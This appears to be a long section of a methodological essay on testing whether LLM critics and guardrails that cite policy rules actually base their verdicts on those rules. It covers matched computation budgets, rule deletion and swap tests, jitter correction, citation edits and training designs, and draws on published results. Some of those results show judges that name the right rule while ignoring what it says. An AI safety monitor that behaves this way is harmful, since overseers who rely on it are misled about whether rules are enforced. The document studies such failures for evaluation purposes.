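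Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, give some idea of what votes can do. They had three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a benchmark of such pairs, showing every pair in both orders. They ran each model with its reasoning on and off, and tried several ways of improving the version that didn't reason. They also counted FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a model performs, which include the work of reading the prompt. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged over the benchmark's four categories:

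| Version | Accuracy | Computation relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (baseline) | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| No reasoning, three runs combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| No reasoning, seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| No reasoning, with a rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Combining three runs tripled the computation and raised accuracy by less than one point, while reasoning raised it by more than ten points with much less computation. Voting corrects only the mistakes that vary from run to run. Outperforming a verdict-only critic that votes over several runs is therefore a fairly easy test for a citing critic, unless the verdict-only critic's answers vary a lot between runs.

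In the safety category, which is the closest to rule-checking, the judge scored 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with reasoning, even though the rubric used less computation. The 1.7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but the smallest model did not, and it scored below 50% with either method. The rubric told the judge what a correct refusal looks like, so it added information as well as a little computation. This makes the result weak evidence about the effect of citation, because a verdict-only critic and a citing critic both already have the rules. But it illustrates that the amount of computation alone is a poor predictor of how well a judge does.

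### Ten hidden steps

The guardrail built by Li and colleagues scored about four points higher on DynaBench when it ran ten hidden steps before its verdict. A version that wrote out its reasoning scored only 0.9 points above that and took almost five times as long. The 0.9-point gap could be noise, given how much the guardrail's scores varied between runs. More hidden steps raised accuracy to 73.5%, slightly above the written version, but also raised the time per reply from 871 to 1,344 milliseconds because each step is another forward pass.

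Ten wordless steps did nearly as well as a paragraph about the rules, so most of the benefit of reasoning didn't depend on putting it into words. But every version included the rule number, so the comparison can't show whether including it helps.

The hidden steps don't work as filler either, given what they were trained to retain. When Li and colleagues removed the part of training that taught the model to copy a reasoning model's internal state at the start of the verdict, accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by nearly 20 points. What the model had learned to compute evidently mattered a great deal, and counting its forward passes wouldn't have shown that.

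One feature worth borrowing from the design is that it fixes the number of hidden steps before the guardrail receives a reply. Two versions with ten steps each would therefore do the same amount of computation before their verdicts, whether or not they then cited a rule number.

### Setting the budget in advance

Most critics that reason determine the length of their own output. Matching critics afterwards by keeping only outputs of similar length can create a difference between them where none exists.

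Suppose 200 replies break a rule, 100 blatantly and 100 subtly. Each critic catches 90 of the blatant violations and 50 of the subtle ones, so the citation requirement has no effect on detection. The verdict-only critic writes about 50 tokens of reasoning on a blatant violation and 200 on a subtle one. The citing critic checks every rule on the list each time, so it always writes about 200.

| Replies compared | Verdict-only critic | Citing critic |
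|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 140 caught (70%) | 140 caught (70%) |
| Only outputs of about 200 tokens | 50 of 100 caught (50%) | 140 of 200 caught (70%) |

Comparing outputs of the same length has produced a 20-point advantage for the citing critic. Output length depends both on how hard the reply is to judge and on whether the critic has to cite a rule. A 200-token output is a sign of a subtle violation when it comes from the verdict-only critic, but not when it comes from the citing critic.

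Comparing the critics only on replies where both wrote the same amount can also mislead. In the example, this leaves the 100 subtle violations, where requiring a citation added no reasoning. If citation helps by making a critic reason for longer, this method discards the replies where citation could have helped.

Filler studies can have the same problem. When Brauer and colleagues had the model Kimi K2.5 write its own filler, it followed the instruction in 71% of attempts, and they scored only those. Accuracy on the systems of equations was 28.7% without filler and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. If the model followed the instruction less often on harder problems, part of that gain comes from excluding those problems. Counting every failed attempt as wrong would reduce the 45.8% to about 33%, though that would be too harsh. In their main experiments, they avoid this problem by inserting the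 filler themselves.

To give both critics the same computation, researchers can set a reasoning budget before either critic reads a reply. They might choose budgets of 0, 50 and 200 tokens based on the lengths they saw on the tuning set, then run both critics on every test reply at each budget. When a critic reaches its limit, the program ends its reasoning and prompts it for a verdict. Researchers then group the verdicts by assigned budget, even when a critic stopped early.

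Critics with the same token limit may still do different amounts of computation. The verdict-only critic might stop after 40 tokens when it could have written 200, so researchers should report both the limit and the number of tokens used. They can use up the remaining tokens with filler or ask the critic to check its answer until the budget runs out, but either changes what the control measures. Cutting a critic off can also hurt its performance, especially if it is halfway through a list of rules, which is a reason to test a budget large enough that neither critic often reaches it.

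### Reading the controls together

Each control matches the citing critic in one respect and differs from it in others, so any of them can mislead when used alone. Here is a set of invented results, all at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Before its verdict, the critic writes | Hit rate | What a tie with the citing critic would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | The requirement has no effect |
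| Nothing, but it votes three times | 61% | The same money spent on repetition does as well |
| Filler | 61% | Extra passes are enough |
| A random rule | 57% | Rereading rule text is enough |
| A quotation from the reply | 62% | Any specific grounds are enough |
| A free explanation | 65% | Thinking aloud is enough |
| The rule it thinks most relevant | 67% | |

A researcher who ran only the filler control would attribute six of the seven points gained to naming the rule. With only the random-rule control, the apparent benefit would be ten points, more than the whole gain. With the free-explanation control, it is two points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero with a few hundred replies.

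Comparing the citing critic with whichever of these controls did best would be unfair, though, because the best of several similar scores is partly luck. Researchers should name the main control before they see the results. The free explanation is probably the best choice, since a designer would most likely use it if citations turned out to be unnecessary.

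## Deleting, rewording or swapping the cited rule

A critic that writes "violation, rule 4" about the kettle reply may have based its verdict on rule 4 or picked the rule afterwards. Researchers can find out which by changing rule 4 and running the critic again on the same reply. If the verdict depends on the rule, it should change when the rule's meaning changes but not when only the wording does.

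### Six changes

Each test starts with the broken replies that the critic flags when it has the full list. The researchers then make one change and read the new verdict:

| Change | On the kettle reply | Correct verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the gold rule | Remove rule 4 | No violation |
| Delete a control rule | Remove rule 5, on the size of refunds | Violation |
| Substitute an irrelevant rule of equal length | "Do not confirm a delivery until the courier has scanned the outgoing parcel" | No violation |
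| Reword the rule and keep its meaning | "Until the warehouse has inspected the returned item, do not promise a refund" | Violation |
| Change the rule's meaning | "You may promise a refund before the warehouse has inspected the returned item" | No violation |
| Replace the citation already written | Change "rule 4" to "rule 5" in the critic's output | Violation, because rule 4 is still on the list |

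To delete the gold rule, a program removes rule 4 and renumbers the other five. Otherwise the list would jump from 3 to 5, and the critic could tell that a rule was missing. If another rule mentions rule 4, that reference must be removed too.

Deleting any rule shortens the list and moves other rules up, and either effect could change a verdict, so the test needs a control, a rule that the reply doesn't break and the critic didn't cite. Rule 6, on card numbers, is a weak control because it has nothing to do with refunds. Rule 5 is better because it concerns refunds but the kettle reply obeys it. Zhang and colleagues included rules like this in their benchmark and call them distractors, meaning rules that relate to the conversation's topic but that nothing in the conversation triggers.

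Swapping the cited rule for another keeps the list the same length and every other rule in its place. If the critic withdraws its flag when the cited rule is deleted but not when it is swapped, the shorter list may have mattered more than the missing rule.

Changing the rule's meaning is a harder test than deleting the rule. Deletion removes the words "promise a refund" along with the prohibition. The permissive version keeps those words, so a critic that only matches words in the reply to words in the list will keep flagging the reply.

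### Subtracting jitter

Some verdicts change even when the prompt is identical. Suppose a critic flags 100 broken replies. It withdraws 4 of those flags when the same prompt is run again, 10 when the control rule is deleted, and 70 when the gold rule is deleted. The gold rule then accounts for 60 withdrawals beyond the 10 that deleting any rule would cause. Those 10 already include random changes, so subtracting the 4 as well would remove them twice. The rerun is still useful because it shows how much of the control's effect is random and how much comes from changing the list of rules.

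Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, show how misleading uncorrected figures can be. They had language models judge whether an AI agent's actions were safe under a written policy, then rewrote the policy and counted how many verdicts flipped. To measure jitter, they ran each original prompt three times at temperature zero and counted how often two runs disagreed. Their main measure is:

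excess flips = share of verdicts that flip after a rewrite − jitter

GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts between identical runs, and between 7% and 9% after each type of rewrite. Across the rewrites that kept the policy's meaning, the rate was 1.1 percentage points higher than between identical runs, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Without the identical runs for comparison, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges.

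By Weng and colleagues' formula, a judge with 5% jitter needs about 185 test cases to detect an excess of five points, and about 477 to detect a smaller excess of three points.

In a deletion test, the random change that matters is from "violation" to "no violation". Choosing replies because the critic flagged them makes such changes more common, since a few will be borderline cases that were flagged by chance. Including only replies flagged in at least two of three runs removes many of these cases.

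### When a verdict should survive deletion

A verdict that stays the same after deletion can still be correct. Suppose the shop also had the rule "Do not make promises the shop may be unable to keep." The kettle reply would break that rule as well as rule 4, so "violation" would still be correct after rule 4 was deleted. Long policies contain many such overlaps. People therefore need to judge each reply again under the shortened list, and the main test should use only replies that no longer break any rule. If a reply breaks several rules, the program has to delete all of those rules.

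General norms cause a similar problem. A critic may flag the refund promise because misleading a customer is wrong whether or not a shop has a rule about it. That verdict is fair if the critic was asked "Is this reply acceptable?", but not if it was told that only the listed rules count. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail from Ant Group's AI Security Lab whose verdicts explicitly depend on the active policy. The guardrail may label a risk safe if the policy doesn't cover it, but must enforce any rule added to the policy. The accompanying benchmark pairs the same content with policies that match it and policies that don't.

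Arbitrary rules avoid most of the difficulty, because no general norm supports them. The researchers could remove rule 4 and add "Do not promise a refund on anything used to heat water." The kettle reply breaks this rule, but nobody would object to the reply if the rule didn't exist. If the critic flags the reply when the rule is present and passes it when the rule is absent, the verdict almost certainly came from the rule. The critic also has to understand that a kettle heats water, so it can't succeed by matching words from the rule.

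Two such rules and two replies make an even stronger test:

| Rule on the list | Reply promises a refund on a kettle | Reply promises a refund on a cool box |
|---|---|---|
| No refund promises on goods that heat water | Violation | No violation |
| No refund promises on goods that keep food cold | No violation | Violation |

Each rule and each reply appears once with each verdict, so a critic that looks only at the reply or only at the rule can get only half of the verdicts right. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark this way in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. None of the fast detectors they tested could reliably combine the rule with the scenario, but step-by-step reasoning could.

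A high score on an ordinary benchmark often doesn't show that a critic has read the rules. Sadhu and colleagues also tried a word-counting classifier that was never given the policy. It could solve four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined, with an AUC of 0.98 on DynaBench, one of the benchmarks Li and colleagues used.

A critic may read an arbitrary rule such as "Do not promise a refund on anything used to heat water" closely because it has no other way to judge the reply, but rely on habit when the rule is familiar. Success with arbitrary rules may therefore not carry over to the shop's real rules, so the test should include both.

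### Deletion tests on guardrails

Li and colleagues ran a deletion test before designing their rule-citing guardrail. They took examples that broke at least one rule, removed only the broken rules and measured how often the verdict changed to "safe". The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for the version that reasons first, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three trained as a guardrail. They concluded that training on policies had weakened DynaGuard-8B's ability to reason about them.

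These percentages depend on how the researchers counted violations that a model had missed before the rules were deleted. Suppose a critic ignores the rules and flags 30 of 100 violations. Deleting the rules changes none of its verdicts. It still scores 70% if every "safe" verdict after deletion counts as a flip, because it had already missed 70 violations, but it scores zero if only the violations it had flagged count.

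Li and colleagues define the rate as the share of unsafe examples whose verdict "correctly flips to safe". The word "flips" suggests that the verdict was first "unsafe", but they don't explain how they treated examples the model had already called safe.

Their other results offer a check, because the models' scores with the full policy match those on the researchers' altered version of DynaBench. Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 63.05% and an F1 of 26.88% there, which together imply that it correctly flagged about 7% of all examples. The same calculation gives about 23% for DynaGuard-4B, so at least that share of the examples must have been violations. Qwen3-4B therefore caught at most about 30% of the violations.

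The researchers probably calculated the flip rate using only the violations that each model had flagged. Qwen3-4B's reported rate was 64%. It should have been about 70% or higher if the violations it missed had counted as flips, and it couldn't have exceeded 30% if the researchers had divided the real changes by all the violations. This inference isn't certain, because deleting a rule might also have led Qwen3-4B to flag some violations it had missed before.

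On that reading, the three rates cover different sets of violations. Qwen3-4B correctly flagged about 7% of the examples as violations, and DynaGuard-8B about 18%. Qwen3-4B may have flagged only the clearest cases, so the 64% and 36% rates aren't directly comparable.

Li and colleagues also report no control deletion. When they only reordered the rules on GuardSet-X, verdicts were consistent on average 80% of the time for Qwen3-4B, 89% for its reasoning version and 87% for DynaGuard-8B. Some of the flips after deletion may therefore have come from disturbing the list. Removing the entire list made the models call almost everything safe, which shows that they used the list but not that they used the right rule.

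This probe didn't include the guardrail that cites rules, but Li and colleagues tested it on the altered DynaBench. They shuffled the rules in half of the examples and deleted the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe ones. The guardrail's accuracy fell from 73.9% on the original benchmark to 72.2% on the altered one, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks that the citing guardrail follows the rules, because the score pools shuffled, shortened and unchanged lists. A critic can also score higher by missing violations. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1% on the altered version, probably because it calls most examples safe and the deletions had made more of them safe. Counting withdrawn flags separately would have been much more informative.

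Sadhu and colleagues tested the same citing guardrail by changing a rule's meaning. The guardrail gave the correct position of the governing rule 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when they replaced that rule with a permissive version. In the shop example, this would be like citing rule 4 against the kettle reply even though rule 4 now says that assistants may promise refunds before an inspection.

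This is the clearest published case of a critic that usually cites the right rule but doesn't base its verdict on the rule's content. Sadhu and colleagues also report that deleting or substituting the governing rule left every detector's accuracy unchanged. Overall accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change, so that finding can't replace a count of withdrawn flags. Some of the detectors, such as Llama Guard 3, never receive the rule, so their failure reflects their design and isn't evidence about critics that do get a list of rules.

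### New wording and new meaning

Weng and colleagues tested both kinds of rewriting. For the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, they restructured sentences, replaced words with equivalents or moved exceptions to the front of the policy. Three annotators compared each pair of versions on six points, including how strong the obligation was, what it covered and which exceptions applied. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that the two versions matched on all six.

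For the meaning-changing test, they wrote a strict and a lenient policy that covered the same risks. The strict version might treat any violation as unsafe, for example, while the lenient one required a clear and significant violation. These are the results for each judge:

| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
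| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues report that the largest excess from an equivalent rewrite was 9.1%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 when they moved the exceptions. Their detailed results contain a larger one, 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when they restructured sentences. Gemini's figures are less reliable than the others because the researchers had to exclude many of its answers as malformed.

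They conclude that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength", but their numbers don't support this. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, several times the excess from any equivalent rewrite. Almost all of these flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 141 verdicts flipped in that direction and none flipped the other way. Jitter would have produced flips in both directions, so it can't explain much of this.

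The number of verdicts that should have flipped is harder to determine. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many cases that human annotators label differently under strict and lenient standards, so a high flip rate is reasonable. But a flip in the right direction can still be wrong for a particular case.

The researchers also estimate that 18% to 43% of each main judge's flips were "unreasonable", meaning that an equivalent rewrite changed the verdict on a clear-cut case. These figures aren't corrected for jitter. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figure was 31%, but most of those unreasonable flips were probably jitter, because its verdicts changed no more often after equivalent rewrites than between identical runs.

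In a further experiment, adding version numbers, audit dates and similar details to the policy flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". This supports the use of control deletions, because it shows that even a change with no bearing on the rules can alter a verdict.

The judges in this study had to return "safe" or "unsafe" without citing a rule, and their verdicts still followed the policy's threshold. A critic's verdict can evidently depend on the content of the rules even when the critic doesn't name one.

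### Swapping a legal authority

In their study of legal judgements, Sadhu and colleagues required seven open models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, to name the authority behind each verdict. In one task, they gave the models the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether there was a violation of Article 8, on private and family life. They then kept the facts and asked about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. In other tasks, they swapped the subject area of a US Supreme Court case or a clause in a confidentiality agreement.

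The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of cases, but the swap changed their verdicts in 0% to 76.7%. Answers changed least often, at most 21.7% of the time, in a task where the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. That text may have been enough to identify the right answer without the name.

Each percentage is based on 30 cases or fewer, so the uncertainty is large and most differences between models could be due to chance. For example, one model changed its verdict in 33% of the human-rights cases, with a 95% range of 15% to 52%.

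A more basic problem is that both verdicts may be correct when they match. If the facts violate neither article, a careful model should answer "no violation" twice. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the correct answers differed. On these, a model that always answered correctly would change its verdict every time. The observed rates were:

| Task | Original sample | Cases where the correct answers differ |
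|---|---|---|
| Human-rights articles | 31% to 59% | 21% to 53% |
| Supreme Court subject areas | 30% to 60% | 33% to 67% |
| Contract clauses | 43% to 50% | 50% to 67% |

The first two rows cover the same five models in both columns, and the third covers six. Rates rose for three of the five models on each court task and for all six on contracts. The restricted contracts sample had only 10 to 12 cases per model.

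Even these figures don't measure reliance directly, because a model can use the authority and still make mistakes. Suppose it answers 80% of the questions correctly under each authority, with independent errors. Its verdict will change when it is right both times (64% of cases) or wrong both times (4%), for a total of 68%. A rate of 67% could therefore come from a model that uses the authority every time. A rate of 21% is much harder to explain this way.

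Wording also accounts for some of the changes. Paraphrasing the human-rights question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts. For every model tested, paraphrasing altered fewer verdicts than the swap did.

Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the article also changes the question. Asking about Article 3 instead of Article 8 poses a new legal problem, and a model may favor a different answer before it is given the facts. The experiment is cleaner with a critic that checks a list of rules, because the question "Does this reply break any of these rules?" stays the same when one rule on the list changes.

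### Changing a citation after the critic has written it

All of these tests change what the critic reads. To test whether the citation it writes affects the verdict, researchers have to change the citation itself. They let a citation-first critic write "rule 4", stop it, replace those words with "rule 5" and let it continue to the verdict. As a control, they stop it at the same point and put "rule 4" back, since restarting the critic partway through might also change the verdict.

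If the critic now outputs "no violation" for the kettle reply, the written citation made its verdict worse. If it still outputs "violation", either it didn't use the citation or its verdict was already fixed before the citation was written.

Researchers can learn more about detection from the opposite edit, which replaces a wrong citation with the right one. If the critic wrote "rule 5" and missed a violation of rule 4, they can insert "rule 4" instead and see whether the critic now flags the reply. This shows how many misses a better citation might have prevented. Researchers also need to insert the most relevant rule when testing replies that contain no violation, because giving the critic a rule may make it more likely to flag any reply. The result is probably an upper limit on the benefit of citing, since in normal use the critic has to find the right rule itself.

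In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to longer intermediate work. They asked 12 open models to write an intermediate structure before answering. In one task, a model marked each step of a student's chemistry solution as right or wrong and then gave a grade. They then changed an entry in the structure, such as the mark for one step, and asked for the answer again. They chose four tasks in which a fixed calculation leads from the structure to the answer, so each edit had one correct answer.

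On three of the four tasks, the share of answers that matched the structure both before and after the edit was around 18 to 23 points lower than the share that matched before it. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, showed an extreme drop when it predicted the output of a short computer program. Its answer agreed with its own step-by-step trace in 74% of cases before the trace was edited, and in only 17% after. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the answer without the trace. A critic is in a similar position, because it still has the reply and all the rules after someone edits its citation.

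The models were more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. If critics do the same, a wrong citation will make a correct verdict wrong more often than a right citation will correct a wrong verdict. But Somov and colleagues introduced errors only where the model's structure had been correct, and made corrections only where it had been wrong. The corrected cases were therefore probably harder, which may explain some of the difference.

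A critic also shouldn't always follow the edit. Unlike the marks in the grading task, which determine the grade, a rule number doesn't determine the verdict, so a good critic should flag the kettle reply even if its edited output cites rule 5.

Somov and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap by having an external program calculate the answer from the structure. The shop could do the same by having the critic mark whether each rule was broken and having software flag any reply marked as breaking a rule. The verdict would then always match the marks, which would make the critic easier to audit, but the marks themselves could still be wrong.

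Their attempts to train models to follow edited structures show that a model can become more accurate without relying more on the structure. On a fact-checking task, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92%. The share of cases in which its answer matched the structure both before and after an edit hardly changed, from 31% to 29%.

### The same deletions in both critics

To learn whether citing makes verdicts depend more on the rules, researchers have to run the same deletions on a critic that must cite a rule and a critic that gives only a verdict, then compare the results. The citing critic may withdraw its flag when rule 4 is deleted, but the verdict-only critic reads the same list, and its verdict may depend on rule 4 just as much.

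Suppose both critics flag the same 100 broken replies when they have the full list. These are the numbers of flags that each withdraws:

| Change | Citation-required critic | Verdict-only critic |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the control rule | 10 | 8 |
| Delete the gold rule | 70 | 55 |

Subtracting each critic's control result and then comparing the critics gives:

(70 − 10) − (55 − 8) = 13 percentage points

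So the citation requirement made 13 more verdicts in every hundred depend on the gold rule, since 60 of the citing critic's verdicts did, compared with 47 of the verdict-only critic's. A researcher who tested only the citing critic might have credited the citation with all 60.

With 100 replies, the 13 points are also quite uncertain. If the four results varied independently, the 95% range would run from about −2 to 28 points. The results are probably correlated because they come from the same replies, which should narrow the range. Even so, several hundred replies would be safer, and researchers should resample whole conversations to estimate the uncertainty, as they would when comparing hits.

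Using only replies that both critics flagged keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out violations that only one critic caught. Researchers can test those separately. If the citing critic catches nine extra violations but stops flagging eight of them when the gold rule is deleted, it probably used the rule to find those eight. The verdict-only critic has no matching set to compare, so this result describes only the extra catches and doesn't measure the effect of citing.

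A critic could also look more dependent on the rules because it reacts more to any change in their text. The control deletion guards against some of this, but rewording the gold rule for both critics is a better check. If the citing critic also withdraws many more flags than the other critic when the rule's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, it has become more sensitive to the text, not necessarily better at applying the rule.

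The 13 points measure reliance on the rule, not how many violations a critic catches. In this example, both critics caught the same 100. The extra reliance could still be useful if the shop changes its policy. If it dropped rule 4 and let assistants promise refunds at once, all 100 replies would become acceptable, but the citing critic would still flag 30 of them and the verdict-only critic 45. A shop that often revises its rules might therefore want the citing critic, even if both critics enforce the current rules equally well.

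## Separating what citation training teaches from what citing does at test time

The comparisons so far use one unchanged model with different instructions. Many rule-citing critics, including the guardrail built by Li and colleagues, learn to cite during training instead. Comparing such a critic with a second one trained on verdicts alone mixes two effects. During training, the answer "violation, rule 4" gives the critic more information about the kettle reply than "violation" does. At test time, writing "rule 4" may help the critic reach its verdict.

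If the gain comes from training, a shop can train its critic with rule numbers and then ask only for verdicts. But if the gain comes from writing the rule number at test time, the critic has to write one for every reply.

### Two ways to train and two ways to test

To separate the effects, researchers train one critic with citations and one without, then test each of them both ways. Here are some invented hit rates, all at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

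| | Tested writing the verdict alone | Tested writing the rule, then the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on verdicts** | 70% | 66% |
| **Trained on rules and verdicts** | 76% | 79% |

The usual comparison, between the top-left and bottom-right cells, shows a gain of nine points. Neither critic in the left column writes a rule, so the six-point gain there comes from training. In the bottom row, writing the rule adds the other three points.

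The top-right cell gives a different split. Writing the rule lowers the verdict-trained critic's score by four points, and citation training raises the score by 13 when both critics write the rule. The verdict-trained critic probably does worse because it never wrote a rule number in training. It may pick a poor rule and then try to make its verdict fit, or it may do worse in any unfamiliar format. The bottom-left cell has a milder form of this problem if the citation-trained critic has never given a verdict alone. Its true score might then be above 76%, which would mean that training adds more than six points and writing adds less than three.

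The bottom-left cell is easy to fix. Half of the training prompts can ask the citing critic for the verdict alone and half for the rule as well, so that it learns both formats. The top-right cell is harder, because teaching a critic to cite normally means giving it the rule labels that it is supposed to lack. Researchers could have it practise the format by stating the rule number in the prompt ("Write 'rule 2', then your verdict"), but the critic might then learn that the number has nothing to do with the verdict. It's safer to base the main estimates on the other three cells and use the top-right one to see how much an unfamiliar format hurts performance.

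All this applies to critics that write the rule before the verdict. If a critic writes the verdict first, as Li and colleagues' guardrail does, researchers need only one comparison. They can train it with and without rule numbers and score only the first word of its output.

### Partial versions of the design

Kazemi Rad and colleagues filled in part of such a table for written reasoning. They trained their models on three forms of each example: with verdicts alone, with reasoning about every rule, and with reasoning only about the rules labelled hard. They then tested the models with reasoning on and off. On hard rules, reasoning raised the F1 of one model, Gemma4-E4B, by seven to nine points both before any training and after this first stage, so the training hardly changed how much reasoning helped that model.

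Their results also include a gain that reasoning at test time can't explain. When the models could choose whether to reason, the first stage of training cut the share of rules they reasoned about to 0.4% for Gemma4-E4B and to zero for Nemotron-Nano-4B. F1 still rose, from 74.8 to 76.5 for Gemma and from 26.8 to 46.3 for Nemotron. The gain could come from the reasoning in the training examples, or from the correct verdicts and output format that the same examples taught. The main experiments can't separate these explanations because they have no version trained on verdicts alone. Every version also gave a separate verdict on each rule, so the results concern reasoning rather than citation.

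Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, did train a version on labels alone. Their method first derives a rulebook from labelled examples. A large model then reads the rulebook and writes reasoning about each training text, and a 4-billion-parameter student learns to produce that reasoning and the label without seeing the rulebook. The researchers also trained one student on reasoning from a teacher that had no rulebook, and another on labels with no reasoning. These are the students' macro-F1 scores, which average F1 over the possible labels:

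| Task | Labels alone | Reasoning, teacher without rulebook | Reasoning, teacher with rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a contract support a statement? | 0.847 | 0.798 | 0.817 |
| Did a conference accept a paper? | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Did a patient return to hospital? | 0.630 | 0.567 | 0.620 |

The student trained on labels alone scored highest on the first three tasks, but on a fourth, spotting false political statements, it scored 0.637 and the rulebook version scored 0.647. After further training by reinforcement learning, the rulebook version matched or beat the label-only student on the first three tasks, but the label-only student did not receive this further training.

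The label-only result is weaker evidence against teaching a critic its reasons than it looks, because the students were trained differently. The label-only student adjusted all of its weights, made four passes through the data and used every example. The others adjusted a small set of added weights, made two passes and used only examples that the teacher had labelled correctly within four attempts. With the rulebook, this filter removed the hardest 11% to 21% of the examples.

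The two right-hand columns make a better comparison because the students had the same settings. The student whose teacher had used the rulebook did two to five points better, even though neither student saw any rules at test time, so the rules seem to have helped through training. The teacher without a rulebook was less accurate and so probably supplied fewer usable examples, which could account for part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues had also told the teacher not to name rules in its reasoning, so their experiment shows how rules can improve training data but doesn't test whether a critic gains from learning to cite.

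### Rule labels without written citations

A separate output head lets a critic learn from rule labels without writing citations. The head is a small extra layer that takes the critic's internal state as input and predicts which rules the reply breaks. When the prediction is wrong, training adjusts both the head and the critic's own network. Researchers remove the head after training, and the critic writes only verdicts both before and after the removal.

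The head should score each rule on the list separately, since lists vary in length and a reply may break several rules. If a reply breaks none, every score should be low. Training the head therefore gives the model slightly more information than training it to cite, because the head's labels also mark which rules the reply obeys. Researchers can avoid this difference by training the head only on violations and having it choose one rule.

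Suppose all three critics give only a verdict at test time, and the verdict-only critic catches 70% of violations, the critic with the head 75%, and the critic trained to write citations 76%. The rule labels would then explain most of the training gain, and learning to write them as text would add little. If the critic with the head caught only 70%, the labels might still be useful, because the head may be a poor way to teach them. A head can learn to predict the rule from information the critic already has, without making the critic use that information in its verdict.

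Li and colleagues train their guardrail's hidden steps in a similar way, using extra layers that they discard before deployment.

### Shuffled citations

Researchers can also train a critic on wrong citations by shuffling the rule numbers among all the violations in the training set and leaving the verdicts unchanged. The answer for the kettle reply might now be "violation, rule 6". A critic trained on these answers writes just as much as one trained on correct citations, and each rule number appears in the training set as often as before, but the numbers are no longer related to the replies.

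The shuffle should cover only violations. If clean replies carry no citation, shuffling across the whole set would train the critic on contradictory answers such as "no violation, rule 4". If clean replies name the nearest rule, researchers can shuffle those citations separately. When each example has its own list of rules, it's better to draw a random rule from that list, because a rule number from another example may not be on it.

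Shuffling will leave some citations correct by chance. If half of the shop's violations break rule 4 and a tenth break each of the other five rules, a random shuffle leaves about 30% of the numbers right (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²). Forcing every number to be wrong would be worse, because each rule 4 violation would get some other number and every other violation would get rule 4. The critic could then learn from the numbers which violations break rule 4. Researchers should accept the chance matches and report how many there are.

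Training on wrong citations may harm the critic, because it could teach the critic that the list of rules is unrelated to the answer and so make it read the rules less closely. The shuffled version therefore needs to be compared with verdicts alone, as the random-rule control does at test time.

### Equal examples, tokens and updates

Both critics should train on the same replies and lists, in the same order, and with the same number of updates (adjustments to the model's weights after each batch of examples). The citing critic will still write more tokens. A fixed phrase added to the other critic's answers, such as "violation, list checked", makes up the difference without giving any information.

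Adding a citation can also reduce how much training focuses on the verdict. Training usually scores a model on every token of the answer and may average those scores. If it does, and "violation, rule 4" is four tokens long, a one-token verdict gets a quarter of the weight it would get alone. The citing critic could then give worse verdicts even if the rule labels were useful. To prevent this, researchers can give the verdict the same weight in every version and add the citation's score separately.

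An experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows how unequal training can make a result hard to interpret. One version of their critic earned rewards mainly for correct verdicts in a valid format. The full version then had a second training stage that added rewards for locating, explaining and fixing errors. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the rate at which the critic's feedback led to a corrected answer rose from 0.6% to 28.2%, while harmful edits rose from 0.9% to 1.8%.

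The full version had more training, so the new rewards may not explain all of the improvement. The measure also counts only corrected answers, so a critic that spots an error but suggests a useless fix gets no credit. Most of the rise could therefore come from better suggestions, with no change in which errors the critic detects. The two versions would have made a good test of detection if both had received equal training and the researchers had compared their verdicts at the same false-alarm rate.

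### Several training runs

Training depends partly on a random seed, a number that sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Two critics that differ only in their seeds will disagree on some replies. Suppose researchers train five pairs of critics, using a different seed for each pair but the same seed for both critics in it, and the citing critic's lead in hits is 4, 1, 6, −2 and 3 points. Researchers who trained only the third pair would have reported a gain of six points, but the average lead across all five is 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to 6.2.

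Testing a finished critic many times doesn't measure this variation. Li and colleagues' 15 repeated runs varied the random choices each finished model made while writing its answers. Zhou and colleagues calculated uncertainty by resampling the test examples 10,000 times, but each of their models came from a single training run.

### Pairs of rejected and corrected replies

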